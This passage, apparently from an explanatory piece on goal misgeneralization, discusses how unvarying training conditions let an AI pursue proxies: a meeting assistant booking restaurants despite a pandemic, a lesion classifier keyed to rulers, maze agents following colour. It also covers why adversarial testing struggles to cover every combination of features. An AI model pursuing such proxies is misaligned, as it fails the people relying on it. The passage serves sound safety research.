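The main obstacle to all these methods is that many conditions stay the same throughout training, and any of them may make a proxy look right. For the assistant that arranged meetings in restaurants, the relevant condition was the absence of a pandemic. Shah and colleagues add that there was also no major world war, and that clean water was cheap in rich countries. They see anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment as a core difficulty.

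The relevant coincidence can also be something nobody thought to record. Shah and colleagues cite a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Adding patients of other ages or images from other cameras might have made such a program more robust without breaking the link between rulers and cancer.

It is also hard to predict which of several coinciding features a network will use. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than color did, but in the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent usually followed color. Both studies used convolutional networks and simple mazes.

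Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If 20 features stay fixed in training and each could take one other value, there are 20 ways to change a single feature but more than a million combinations. A regret-maximizing adversary can search these combinations without trying them all, but only if someone has made the features adjustable. Someone also has to decide the correct reward in each new situation. A designer of the meeting assistant who had never considered a pandemic would have had no reason to simulate one, or to decide how much reward a restaurant booking should earn during it.
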